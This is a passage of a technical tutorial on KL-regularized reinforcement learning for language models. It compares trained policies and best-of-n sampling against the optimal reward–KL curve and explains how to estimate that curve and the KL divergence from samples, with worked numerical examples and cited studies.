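Best-of-4 earns about 97% of the possible gain over the reference model. Its gap below the curve is 0.0077 before rounding. This matches the gap identity, which sets the gap equal to β times the KL from best-of-4 to the optimal policy (0.235 × 0.0327 = 0.0077). The KL in the other direction is 0.046 nats. The lowest-KL policy with the same reward as best-of-4 has a KL of 0.413 nats, so best-of-4 uses 0.032 nats more than necessary. Best-of-4 nearly eliminates the worst response, whereas the optimal policy keeps it at 4% and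 moves more probability to the best one.

Rewind-and-repeat draws from the reference model until a response reaches a threshold. In the table, it rejects only the worst response. Because it treats the middle and best responses alike, its gap is 0.052, almost seven times that of best-of-4. The KL from rewind-and-repeat to the optimal policy directly above it is 0.20 nats, but the KL in the other direction is infinite because rewind-and-repeat never returns the worst response. These results agree with the plot by Beirami and colleagues, in which best-of-n almost matches the optimal curve and rewind-and-repeat does worse.

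The numbers can also be used to test evaluation code. Given the best-of-4 probabilities, the code should return a reward of 0.717 and a KL of 0.445. If it doesn't, it needs to be fixed before any training.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

In reasoning training, the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the pass/fail formula derived earlier gives the whole optimal curve.

If the reference model's pass rate p is 0.25, any policy with perfect accuracy has a KL of at least log 4 = 1.39 nats. A policy that always gives the same correct answer has a KL of log 100 = 4.61 nats if the reference model gives that answer with probability 0.01. Rewind-and-repeat produces the perfect policy with the lowest KL if it stops at the first correct answer, which takes four draws on average.

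Best-of-n is optimal for this reward at every n, provided it breaks ties at random. It passes unless all n draws fail, so its pass rate is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Random tie-breaking keeps the correct answers in proportion to one another, and likewise the wrong ones. Best-of-n therefore multiplies every correct answer's probability by (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p and every wrong answer's by (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The optimal policy does the same when exp(1/β) equals the ratio of these two factors, and every n above 1 has such a β. For p = 0.25, the results are:

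| n | Pass rate | KL (nats) | Matching β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.438 | 0.083 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 0.684 | 0.415 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.990 | 1.319 | 0.18 |

The usual formula for the KL of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 1.84 nats at n = 16. Plotting that value would make an optimal method look inefficient.

### How training can lose correct answers

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) tests for collapse on a simple problem with K correct arms and one wrong arm. The policy has one adjustable score, or logit, per arm, and exponentiates and normalises these to get probabilities. It learns by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

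Without the KL penalty, the exact gradient changes each logit in proportion to π(y) · (r(y) − average reward). All correct answers have the same reward, so the logit of the most probable one rises fastest. Suppose the reference model gives correct answer A a probability of 0.15, correct answer B 0.10 and a wrong answer 0.75. After many tiny exact steps, the pass rate reaches 99%, with A at 0.873 and B at 0.117. A was 1.5 times as likely as B at the start and is now 7.5 times as likely. The policy's KL from the reference model is 1.51 nats, while the minimum for the same pass rate is 1.32.

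This policy can represent any distribution, and training involved no sampling, so the extra 0.19 nats must come from the path training took. If A and B had started equal, exact steps would have kept them equal. In a test where the correct arms start equally likely, any imbalance must therefore come from sampling.

A KL penalty eventually restores the right proportions, but it corrects each answer's logit in proportion to both β and the answer's current probability. An answer whose probability has fallen close to zero therefore recovers very slowly when β is small.

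### Trained policies with a known optimum

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) tests an algorithm for a million rounds on a five-armed bandit with random rewards and a uniform reference policy, using settings equivalent to β = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. With strong regularisation, the learned policy stayed near the reference and converged towards the exact optimum, while with weak regularisation it approached the policy that always picks the best arm. The second result is consistent with learning the optimum, because at β = 0.02 the optimal policy is 148 times as likely to pick an arm as one whose reward is 0.1 lower.

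*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) tested such predictions on a policy with 100 possible responses, trained from equal probabilities for 3,000 steps with 32 samples per step. One test had two groups of good responses. The group with reward 0.75 had a reference log-probability of about −4.05 per response, and the group with reward 1.0 had about −5.95. The optimal policy makes the two groups equally likely when β equals the reward difference divided by the log-probability difference, which is 0.25/1.90 = 0.13. As predicted, the trained policy favored the lower-reward group at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward group at β = 0.10.

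They conclude that the optimal policy under the training objective itself often has little variety. At β = 0.001, a difference of 0.1 in reward multiplies the relative odds of two responses by more than 10⁴³. A policy that collapses onto the top response may therefore be on the optimal curve, and the only way to tell is to compare it with the optimal policy.

Their experiment with a real language model is harder to explain this way. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. Across a range of β and seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the reference model already preferred. The optimal policy would have kept the reference model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so the objective explains the preference for 1, but it explains the complete loss of 2 only if the reference model almost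 never chose 2. A run that ended on 2 could not have been near the optimum.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) extends the comparison to policies that write text. One task uses a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories and a classifier that scores how toxic a story is. The target is the reference model reweighted by the classifier's probability, which is the optimal policy at β = 1 when the reward is the log of that probability. There are too many possible stories to list, but one can draw exact samples from the target by sampling stories from the reference model and keeping each with the probability the classifier assigns it. These samples also help to bound the unknown normalising constant from above and below, which then gives the KL in both directions.

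The other tasks were writing one-star reviews with GPT-2 Medium and filling in 15 tokens before a given 10-token ending, with results averaged over 2,000 endings. The experiments compared PPO with distributional policy gradient (DPG), which minimises KL(π_β ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π_β).

| Task | Algorithm | KL(π ‖ π_β) | KL(π_β ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| Toxic stories | DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 |
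| One-star reviews | PPO | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| One-star reviews | DPG | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Infilling | PPO | 19.37 | 14.07 |
| Infilling | DPG | 13.27 | 4.90 |

On toxic stories, each algorithm did better in the direction it minimises, so a comparison in only one direction would have favoured one of them. On the other tasks, DPG did better in both directions. The difference on reviews is uncertain because PPO's result was 1.04 ± 0.31.

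The infilling result is clearer. DPG came about 6 nats closer to the target than PPO did, by the measure that PPO is trained to minimise. If the two policies used the same kind of network, limits on what that network can represent cannot explain PPO's extra shortfall. However, DPG had the advantage of training on exact samples from the target, while PPO trained only on its own.

### Finding the cause of a shortfall

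Suppose a developer wants the optimal policy for β = 0.235 in the three-response problem. The table shows a correct run and four faulty ones. The first faulty run uses the wrong β, and the second stops after a single gradient step of size 10. The third uses a policy that cannot distinguish the middle response from the best one, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. The fourth penalises KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π_ref).

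| Run | Reward | KL (nats) | Gap below curve | KL(π ‖ π_β) | KL(π_β ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.724 | 0.445 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| β set to 0.5 | 0.617 | 0.114 | 0 | 0.126 | 0.117 |
| Stopped early | 0.606 | 0.151 | 0.029 | 0.211 | 0.277 |
| Limited policy | 0.626 | 0.204 | 0.029 | 0.178 | 0.225 |
| Reversed penalty | 0.757 | 0.665 | 0.013 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

The run with the wrong β is perfectly efficient, so only β needs correcting. The early-stopped run and the limited policy have the same gap and similar rewards, which makes them hard to distinguish on the reward–KL plot. The reversed penalty produces the highest reward, and without the optimal curve it could be mistaken for an improvement.

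A plot of each response's log-ratio against its reward is more informative. For an optimal policy, the points lie on a straight line with slope 1/β. The run with the wrong β also gives a straight line, but its slope is 2 instead of 4.3. In the limited policy, the middle and best responses have the same log-ratio despite their different rewards. In the early-stopped run, the middle response has a higher log-ratio than the best one. The middle response was six times as common at the start, so the first gradient step raised its logit more.

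Whether stopping early puts a policy below the curve depends on the path the algorithm takes. In this problem, a small step in the gradient's initial direction achieves only 89% of the optimal reward gain at the same KL. An algorithm that adds a multiple of each response's reward to its logit follows the optimal curve from the start, so stopping early leaves it at the wrong β but still on the curve.

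Training further with smaller steps helps show whether a gap from the target comes from early stopping or a limited policy. The early-stopped run should approach the target, while the limited policy stays where it is. Replacing the limited policy with a full table of logits should close its gap. Another check is to start training at the optimal policy. A correct algorithm with exact gradients stays there, but one with a reversed penalty drifts away. GX-Chen and colleagues cite evidence that GRPO, which is meant to penalise KL(π ‖ π_ref), may have estimated the gradient of the reversed penalty.

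Dymetman's toy experiment shows that more than one cause can operate at once. Each response consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and it passes if its first and last tokens match. The reference model passes about 35% of the time. The limited policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so its choice of the last token cannot depend directly on the first. At β = 0.2, exact-gradient training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and by β = 0.1 nearly all the probability was on one of those sequences.

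Dymetman attributes the collapse to the policy's limits, but those limits cannot fully explain it. The three repeating sequences have a combined reference probability of about 0.18. The limited policy could choose the first token in proportion to these sequences' reference probabilities and then repeat it, which would always pass, with a KL of log(1/0.18) = 1.7 nats. Always producing the same one of these sequences also passes but has a higher KL, so its objective is worse at every β. Training therefore missed a better policy that the limited policy could have represented.

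Dymetman's own follow-up suggests the same thing. When he removed the restriction so that the policy could represent the optimum, training from the reference model still collapsed at small β. Starting from the solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse. A developer who sees this pattern could try lowering β gradually.

For right-or-wrong rewards, it helps to measure the distribution over correct answers separately from accuracy. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains several methods with exact gradients and compares them by pass rate, by how many kinds of correct answer appear in 64 samples, and by the KL from the reference model's distribution over correct answers to the policy's. At similar accuracy, a new penalty called CoKL covered more kinds of correct answer than the alternatives and had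 a much lower KL over correct answers. This KL is zero for the optimal policy under the ordinary penalty, so if a run with that penalty has a higher value and its policy can represent the optimum, training failed to reach it.

Finally, an algorithm may fall below the curve because it has a different goal. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called MARA, which adjusts the rewards of good responses until the optimal policy makes them all equally likely. If the reference model splits its correct responses 80/20 between two answers, an even split adds 0.22 nats of KL, exactly as much as always giving the more common answer. Both policies therefore fall equally far below the curve on the reward–KL plot, although the even split is more varied than the reference model and the other policy has no variety.

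### What small problems cannot show

In a small problem, the algorithm soon samples every response. GX-Chen and colleagues drew 96,000 samples from 100 possible responses, almost 1,000 per response. If a real reference model gave the only correct answer a probability of one in a million, 96,000 samples from it would have about a 9% chance of including that answer. The optimal policy could still make the answer common, but a policy-gradient algorithm would probably have no correct sample to learn from.

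A table of logits also leaves out generalisation. Changing one response's logit affects the other responses' probabilities only through normalisation, whereas changing a network's parameters affects many responses and prompts at once. Unlike a table, a network trained on one problem may therefore get better at another or lose an unrelated ability.

The range of KL is narrow too. No optimal policy in the three-response problem has a KL above log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, while the runs of Bai and colleagues sometimes reached tens of nats. A small problem with an exact reward also can't be used to study errors in a learned reward model.

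Rankings may not carry over either. Measured by KL(π ‖ π_β), PPO did better than DPG on toxic stories but much worse on infilling, even though both tasks used the same small story model. A failure on a small problem is more useful evidence than a success. If an algorithm misses an optimum that its policy can represent, even with exact rewards and gradients, there is little reason to expect a larger model to fix the problem.

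## Draw the optimal and best-of-n curves for a real language model

A real language model has too many possible responses to list, so we can't calculate its optimal curve exactly. We can estimate it by sampling responses from the reference model and scoring them with the reward model. The same scored responses also give the curve for best-of-n, a policy that anyone with both models can run. We can then judge a trained policy against the two curves.

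### Estimate the optimal curve from samples

The covariance formula derived earlier expresses the optimal policy's reward in terms of the reference model alone. Monteiro Paes and colleagues turn it into a procedure that involves no training:

1. For each prompt, draw n responses from the reference model. They used n = 10,000.
2. Score each response with the reward model to get rewards r₁, …, rₙ, and compute their mean.
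3. Choose a β and give each response the weight wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/β), so that the weights sum to 1.
4. Compute the weighted average reward, Σ wᵢrᵢ, which estimates the optimal policy's reward. Subtract the plain mean from step 2 to get the gain.
5. Estimate the optimal policy's KL as (Σ wᵢrᵢ)/β − log Ẑ, where Ẑ is the average of exp(rᵢ/β) over the n responses.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for other values of β, using the same responses. Their values ran from 0.01 to 10.
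7. For each β, average the gain and the KL over all prompts and plot the result as one point.

The first two steps take almost all the compute. With 100 prompts and 10,000 responses per prompt, there are a million responses to generate and score, while the sweep over β takes seconds. The sampling settings must match the distribution that counts as the reference model. Sampling at a lower temperature, for example, would produce the optimal curve of a different model. The code should also subtract the highest reward from all the rewards before exponentiating. This doesn't change the gain or the KL, and it avoids numbers such as exp(1000), which is what a reward of 10 gives at β = 0.01.

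Suppose a prompt has just four sampled responses, with rewards 0, 1, 1 and 2. The plain mean is 1, and the procedure gives:

| β | Weight of the best response | Estimated gain | Estimated KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.462 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.762 | 0.656 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.385 |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues drew the curve for two tasks. In the first, Pythia-1B summarised Reddit posts after fine-tuning on example summaries. In the second, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr answered prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, and the reward model favoured safe answers.

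They then checked how many samples the estimate needs. At a fixed β, the gain usually settled with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt, though it took more when β was small. The curves from 1,000 and 10,000 responses were nearly the same over most of the KL range. With 10 or 100 responses, the curve was too low and stopped too early. They conclude that about 1,000 responses per prompt are enough, and list the slow convergence at small β as a limitation.

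### The estimated KL cannot exceed log n

A short calculation explains why the curve stops. The definition of the weights implies that log(n·wᵢ) = rᵢ/β − log Ẑ. Averaging both sides with the weights wᵢ turns the KL estimate into

estimated KL = Σ wᵢ log(n·wᵢ) = log n − H(w), where H(w) = −Σ wᵢ log wᵢ

H(w), the entropy of the weights, is never negative, so the estimated KL cannot exceed log n, however small β is and however far the true optimal policy is from the reference model. The limit is 4.61 nats for 100 responses, 6.91 for 1,000 and 9.21 for 10,000. In the four-response example it is log 4 = 1.386 nats, and the estimate in the last row of the table is just below that.

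Monteiro Paes and colleagues' curves end at 9.14 nats for the safety task and 7.96 for summarisation. The distance from the limit gives the effective number of responses that share the weight, exp(H(w)). At 9.14 nats this number is about 1.07, so for a typical prompt the estimate depends almost entirely on one response out of 10,000. At 7.96 nats it is about 3.5. The summarisation curve probably ends sooner because its rewards vary much less, so the smallest β, 0.01, is larger relative to their spread.

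As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the highest-reward response, so the estimated reward becomes the maximum of the n samples. The average of that maximum is, by definition, the expected reward of best-of-n. An optimal curve estimated from 10,000 responses therefore ends at the expected height of best-of-10,000 for any model and any reward. The largest gain on the safety task was 2.764 for the estimated optimum and 2.722 for best-of-n, compared with 0.387 and 0.385 on summarisation. This agreement is partly built into the method, so it is weak evidence that best-of-n is optimal.

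Agreement at lower KL is more informative. Best-of-100 has a KL of at most 3.6 nats, and at that KL a pool of 10,000 responses has an effective size of about 270.

Gaussian rewards show how far the end of the estimated curve can be from the truth, because the true optimal gain is then σ√(2 · KL):

| Responses per prompt | Limit on KL (nats) | Estimated gain at the limit | True optimal gain at that KL |
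|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ |
| 100 | 4.61 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 3.85σ | 4.29σ |

Even with 10,000 responses, the estimate at the limit is 10% too low.

The estimated curve is too low on average at every point. It is the exact optimal curve for a reference model that picks among the n sampled responses with equal probability. Its tangent line for each β starts at β log Ẑ instead of β log Z_β. Ẑ is correct on average, but log Ẑ is too low on average because the logarithm is concave. All the tangent lines are therefore too low on average, and so is the curve, which is their minimum.

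With a pass/fail reward, the estimate can miss the entire gain. If the reference model passes once in 100,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance that all 10,000 sampled responses fail. The estimated gain is then zero at every β, although a policy 11.5 nats from the reference model would always pass. Monteiro Paes and colleagues plot confidence intervals by resampling their data, but resampling cannot reveal this error because it never adds a response that was missing from the pool.

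A policy can therefore appear above the estimated curve without beating the optimum. Even best-of-n can do so. In the four-response example, the average maximum over the six possible pairs is 1.5, so best-of-2 has an estimated gain of 0.5. Its KL is at most 0.193 nats, as derived below. The estimated optimal policy at β = 1 has a lower gain, 0.462, and a higher KL, 0.222 nats.

A simple precaution is to recompute the curve from a random half of the responses and cut the plot where the two curves diverge. Extending the limit by one nat takes 2.7 times as many responses, and a limit of 20 nats would take 485 million per prompt. Ziegler and colleagues had the same problem with their early curve. This method cannot provide an optimal curve for policies tens of nats from the reference model.

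### The KL of best-of-n

Best-of-n is a useful second baseline because it is a real policy, so its combination of reward and KL is achievable. A trained policy with a lower reward than best-of-n at the same KL is therefore inefficient, even if the estimate of the optimal curve is inaccurate.

One pool of N scored responses is enough to estimate the reward of best-of-n for many values of n. For each n, the estimate is the maximum reward in a subset of size n, averaged over all such subsets. This average can be computed without enumerating the subsets, because once the rewards are sorted from lowest to highest, the i-th is the maximum of C(i−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is correct on average but becomes noisy as n approaches N, where only one subset remains.

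The KL has a well-known formula. Suppose that no two responses have the same reward and that each response has a negligible probability. As with win rate earlier, replace each response's reward with its quantile u, which is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference model. The highest of n draws is below u only if all n are, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of the highest is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of a response at quantile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the log-ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u under best-of-n is −1/n, which gives

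KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 0.19 nats for n = 2, 0.64 for n = 4, 3.6 for n = 100 and 8.2 for n = 10,000. It doesn't depend on the model or the reward.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound, and they list several papers that treat it as exact. In a real model, each response has a positive probability and occupies an interval of quantiles from a to b, where b − a is its probability under the reference model. Best-of-n returns it with probability bⁿ − aⁿ, so its log-ratio is a single number, log((bⁿ − aⁿ)/(b − a)). The derivation above instead lets the log-ratio rise from a to b, as if best-of-n could favour the upper part of the interval over the lower part, when both parts are the same response.

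To compare the two, write t(u) = n·uⁿ⁻¹ for the factor in the derivation. The formula adds up the average of t log t over each interval, while the true KL uses the average of t first and then applies the logarithm. Since t log t is a convex function, the first quantity is at least as large as the second on every interval. Adding up the intervals gives

KL(best-of-n ‖ π_ref) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

In their two-response example from the first section, best-of-n misses the rewarded response with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and its KL is log 2 minus the entropy of a coin flip with that probability. The KL cannot exceed log 2 = 0.693 nats, but the formula grows without limit. At n = 4, the true KL is 0.459 and the formula gives 0.636. At n = 1,000, the values are 0.693 and 5.9.

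The formula's error depends on n and on the probabilities of the responses. Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws from the reference model are identical. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the formula is off by at most 0.02 nats at n = 100. At n = 10,000 the bound is 200 nats, which is too loose to be useful. The error is large when the best response is so common that the n draws are likely to contain it many times. In that case, the error grows roughly like log(nε), where ε is the probability of the best response.

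Gui and colleagues reply that individual responses are so improbable in practice that the formula is almost exact. This is reasonable for long, open-ended responses but not for every prompt. Beirami and colleagues tested four prompts on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and rewarded responses for being probable under the reference model. For prompts whose answers vary little, such as a request for the capital of France, the formula was already loose at n around 20. Rewarding probable responses makes the error larger, but they saw a similar pattern when they rewarded short responses instead.

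They also propose an estimator that corrects most of the error. Run best-of-n, look up the probability ε of the returned response under the reference model, and compute

d(ε) = (1 − ε)ⁿ · [ log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n ] + (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) · log( (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε )

The next step is to average d(ε) over many runs and prompts. The estimator treats the returned response as the best possible one, occupying the quantiles from 1 − ε to 1. The second term is the exact contribution of that interval, and the first term applies the continuous formula to everything below it. When nε is tiny, d(ε) is close to log n − (n − 1)/n. When nε is large, d(ε) is close to log(1/ε), the KL of a policy that always gives that response.

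The estimate never exceeds the formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average is also never below the true KL, and the conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases. They prove that d is an upper bound on the true KL when ε is the probability of the best possible response, which is usually unknown.

The three-response problem from the previous section, with reference probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, shows how much the choice matters. All the figures are for best-of-4:

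| Method | KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.445 |
| Average of the estimator | 0.494 |
| Bound using the best response | 0.635 |
| Formula | 0.636 |

The proven bound barely improves on the formula here because the best response is rare. The estimator removes about three quarters of the error because best-of-4 usually returns the middle response, which is common.

At a KL of 0.636, the optimal policy has a reward of 0.765, so someone who used the formula would conclude that best-of-4 achieves 82% of the possible gain instead of 97%, and that it falls 0.048 below the optimal curve instead of 0.008. Published best-of-n curves that use the formula therefore make best-of-n look less efficient than it is and trained policies look better by comparison. The formula is still safe for showing that a trained policy is inefficient, because a policy below the formula's best-of-n curve is also below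 the true one.

Best-of-n also has a limited range. Its KL is at most log n, so reaching 20 nats would take hundreds of millions of draws per answer. A variant called blockwise best-of-n can reach a higher KL with fewer draws. It generates several versions of a short block of tokens, keeps the best and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues prove that, with n versions of each block, its KL is at most the average number of blocks times (log n − (n − 1)/n). With five blocks and four versions of each, the bound is 3.2 nats, the same as for best-of-64 on whole responses, but the model generates only about a sixteenth as many tokens. However, the reward model must be able to score unfinished responses.

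### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

Several theoretical results describe best-of-n as nearly optimal, but they rest on different assumptions and do not all concern expected reward.

In their setting of independent tokens and additive rewards, Yang and colleagues let the response length m grow and set n = exp(mδ), so that best-of-n has a KL of at most δ nats per token. In the limit, tokens appear in its responses in the same proportions as under the optimal policy with that KL, so the two policies earn the same reward per token. The KL between them, divided by m, goes to zero because policies with nearly equal reward and KL must resemble each other.

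This leaves room for a large difference between whole responses. Most readers would call a KL of 0.001 nats per token "close to zero", but it adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens. The number of draws also quickly becomes impractical as responses get longer. At δ = 0.05, a 200-token response needs n = 22,000, and a 400-token response needs n = 485 million.

Real models don't draw their tokens independently. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The reward must still be a sum of local terms, but a learned reward model usually scores the response as a whole. The result also still covers only the KL per token as the length grows.

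They also ask when best-of-n is exactly optimal for responses of any kind, without a limit. Best-of-n weights a response by its quantile to the power n − 1, and the optimal policy weights it by exp(r/β). If no two responses have equal rewards, these weights match only when the probability that a response from the reference model has a reward of at most s is

exp( (s − b) / (β(n − 1)) ) for s ≤ b

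where b is the highest possible reward. In such a distribution, rewards are most common just below the maximum and become exponentially rarer further down. Best-of-n then follows the optimal curve at every n. The right-or-wrong rewards in the previous section are another exact case, which the theorem does not cover because many responses have the same reward.

This theorem may explain a numerical result from Yang and colleagues, who generated random reference models and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible responses, they found that the KL from best-of-n to the optimal policy never exceeded 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 possible responses, it was below 0.5 nats. Their reward is the logarithm of a randomly generated probability. If they produced those probabilities by normalising uniform random numbers, the rewards have almost exactly the distribution for which best-of-n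 is optimal, so the test is weak evidence about other rewards.

Gui and colleagues consider win rate against the reference model instead of expected reward, and assume that rewards are continuous. Best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of comparisons, because it draws n of the n + 1 responses and each is equally likely to be the best. At the same KL, the optimal policy for win rate wins at most one percentage point more. The largest difference is at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% and the optimal policy 67.6%. These results hold for any model and any continuous reward. But win rate ignores how much better the winning response is, so a near-optimal win rate doesn't imply a near-optimal expected reward.

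Gaussian rewards provide a check. If their standard deviation is σ, the expected maximum of four draws is 1.03σ above the mean. The formula gives a KL of 0.636 nats for best-of-4, and the optimal policy at that KL gains σ√(2 × 0.636) = 1.13σ. Best-of-4 therefore achieves 91% of the gain possible at its KL. The optimal policy could match its reward with a KL of 0.53 nats, about 0.11 nats less.

The same calculation for other reward distributions shows that the upper tail decides the matter. The table gives the gain of best-of-n as a share of the optimal gain at the same KL, assuming that the formula for KL is accurate:

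| Rewards under the reference model | Best-of-4 | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential tail below a maximum | 100% | 100% |
| Uniform (equivalent to win rate) | 99% | 100% |
| Gaussian | 91% | 93% |
| Exponential tail above a minimum | 68% | 76% |

When a few responses have exceptionally high rewards, the optimal policy concentrates on them much more than best-of-n does. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards, so it favors an outstanding response no more than one that narrowly beats the rest. The upper end of a histogram of the sampled rewards shows whether there are such outliers, so it is worth checking before using best-of-n as a stand-in for the optimum.

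Averaging over prompts can widen the gap, because using the same n for every prompt gives them all roughly the same KL instead of the same β. In the earlier example of two prompts with standard deviations of 1 and 3, equal KL achieved 89% of the best average gain. Best-of-4 would achieve about 82% on those prompts, because it also falls 9% short of the optimum within each prompt. Averaging does not widen the gap for win rate.

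Monteiro Paes and colleagues found better results for best-of-n than the worst of these cases. They varied n from 1 to 10,000 and computed the KL with the estimator of Beirami and colleagues. Best-of-n was on or near the estimated optimal curve at every KL, while their PPO and GRPO runs fell well below it. In the middle of the range, where the estimated curve draws on hundreds of responses, this is real evidence that best-of-n is efficient for their two reward models. Best-of-n could still fall several percent short of the optimum, because a gap of that size is hard to see on a plot and the estimated curve is slightly low.

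## Estimate a trained model's KL from samples

To plot a trained policy beside the optimal and best-of-n curves, we need its average reward and its KL. We can estimate the average reward by scoring a sample of the policy's responses. KL is harder to compute because it is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of 100 tokens. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, do not expect an efficient exact method to exist for neural language models.

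We can still calculate the probability of any single response under both models. Usually, we sample responses from the trained policy, use both models to compute each response's token probabilities, and average some function of the log-ratio. The log n limit on the estimated optimal curve does not apply here because the responses come from the trained policy.

### Four estimators

Write ℓ for the log-ratio of a sampled response. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three functions of ℓ that one can average over the samples:

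k1 = ℓ

k2 = ℓ²/2

k3 = ℓ + exp(−ℓ) − 1

k1 is unbiased because its expected value is the KL by definition. It is also noisy. When the two models are close, about half of the log-ratios are negative, and even the average of a small sample can be negative.

k2 is never negative. Its average is close to KL when the models are close, but not otherwise.

k3 adds a correction to k1. The quantity exp(−ℓ) is the response's reference probability divided by its policy probability. Its average over the policy's responses is exactly 1, provided that the policy can produce everything the reference model can. The correction exp(−ℓ) − 1 therefore averages zero and leaves k3 unbiased. It is high when ℓ is low, so for small ℓ the two largely cancel and the noise falls. k3 is never negative, because exp(−ℓ) is at least 1 − ℓ.

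Amini and colleagues propose a fourth estimator, based on Rao-Blackwellisation, a statistical technique that replaces a random quantity with its exact conditional average. At each position in a sampled response, they replace the log-ratio of the sampled token with its average over the whole vocabulary, which is the exact KL between the two next-token distributions. The estimate for one response is the sum

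Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_ref(· | x, y_<t) )

where y_<t is the part of the response before token t. By the chain rule, the average of this sum over the policy's responses is the whole-response KL. The estimate still depends on which prefixes the policy happened to produce, but not on the luck of each next-token draw.

| Estimator | Bias | Main source of variance | Can be negative? | Needed at each token |
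|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | None | Ordinary spread of log-ratios | Yes | Two probabilities |
| k2 | Small at low KL, large at high KL | Responses with extreme log-ratios | No | Two probabilities |
| k3 | None in theory | Rare responses with enormous values | No | Two probabilities |
| Rao-Blackwellised | None | Differences between sampled prefixes | No | Two full next-token distributions |

The Rao-Blackwellised estimator adds little computation, because a language model computes its full next-token distribution anyway. *JuDi* (2026) reports that summing over the whole vocabulary was 1.8 times as fast as the fastest version restricted to the most probable tokens, because selecting those tokens took longer than the sum.

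Storage is a bigger obstacle. At 4 bytes per probability, the distributions for one 1,000-token response take up 400 megabytes per model. According to *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026), production systems keep only the probabilities of the top tokens, typically 20 at most, and the total probability of the rest. Treating the rest as one token can only lower the KL, so an estimate from such records is too low on average. An evaluation can avoid storing the distributions by rerunning both models on the saved responses and keeping only the KL at each position.

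Some software changes k1 to avoid negative values. AlpacaFarm, an open-source framework for alignment training, replaces them with zero. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) points out that this reduces the variance but biases the estimate. The bias can be severe when the replacement is applied to every token. If a token's log-ratio has a Gaussian distribution and its KL is 0.005 nats, the average after replacing negative values is 0.042 nats. Over 300 such tokens, the estimate is 12.7 nats instead of 1.5.

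### How the noise grows with KL

Schulman tested k1, k2 and k3 on two Gaussian distributions with equal widths and different means. In that case the log-ratio is also Gaussian, with mean KL and variance 2 · KL, so we can extend his comparison to any KL. The table gives the standard deviation (SD) for a single sample:

| True KL (nats) | Average of k2 | SD of k1 | SD of k2 | SD of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
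| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 60 | 4.5 | 47 | 22,000 |

Schulman compared the three estimators at KLs of 0.005 and 0.5 nats, where k3 is the best. Above about 0.63 nats, k3 is noisier than k1. At 10 nats, an ordinary value on a reward–KL plot, k3 is useless and k2 averages six times the true value. k1 needs about 2,000 responses there to bring its standard deviation down to 0.1 nats.

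These figures apply k3 to whole responses. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, note that training software commonly estimates KL for each token and adds up the estimates. The sum is still unbiased and can be far less noisy. If 10 nats are spread evenly over 500 tokens, each with a Gaussian log-ratio, the summed k3 estimate has a standard deviation of 0.64 nats, compared with 4.5 for k1. k3's advantage over k1 shrinks, and can reverse, when a few tokens account for most of the KL.

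### An example where k3 misleads

Suppose a token has two possible values. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, while the reference model gives each 0.5. The true KL is 0.999 × log(0.999/0.5) + 0.001 × log(0.001/0.5) = 0.685 nats.

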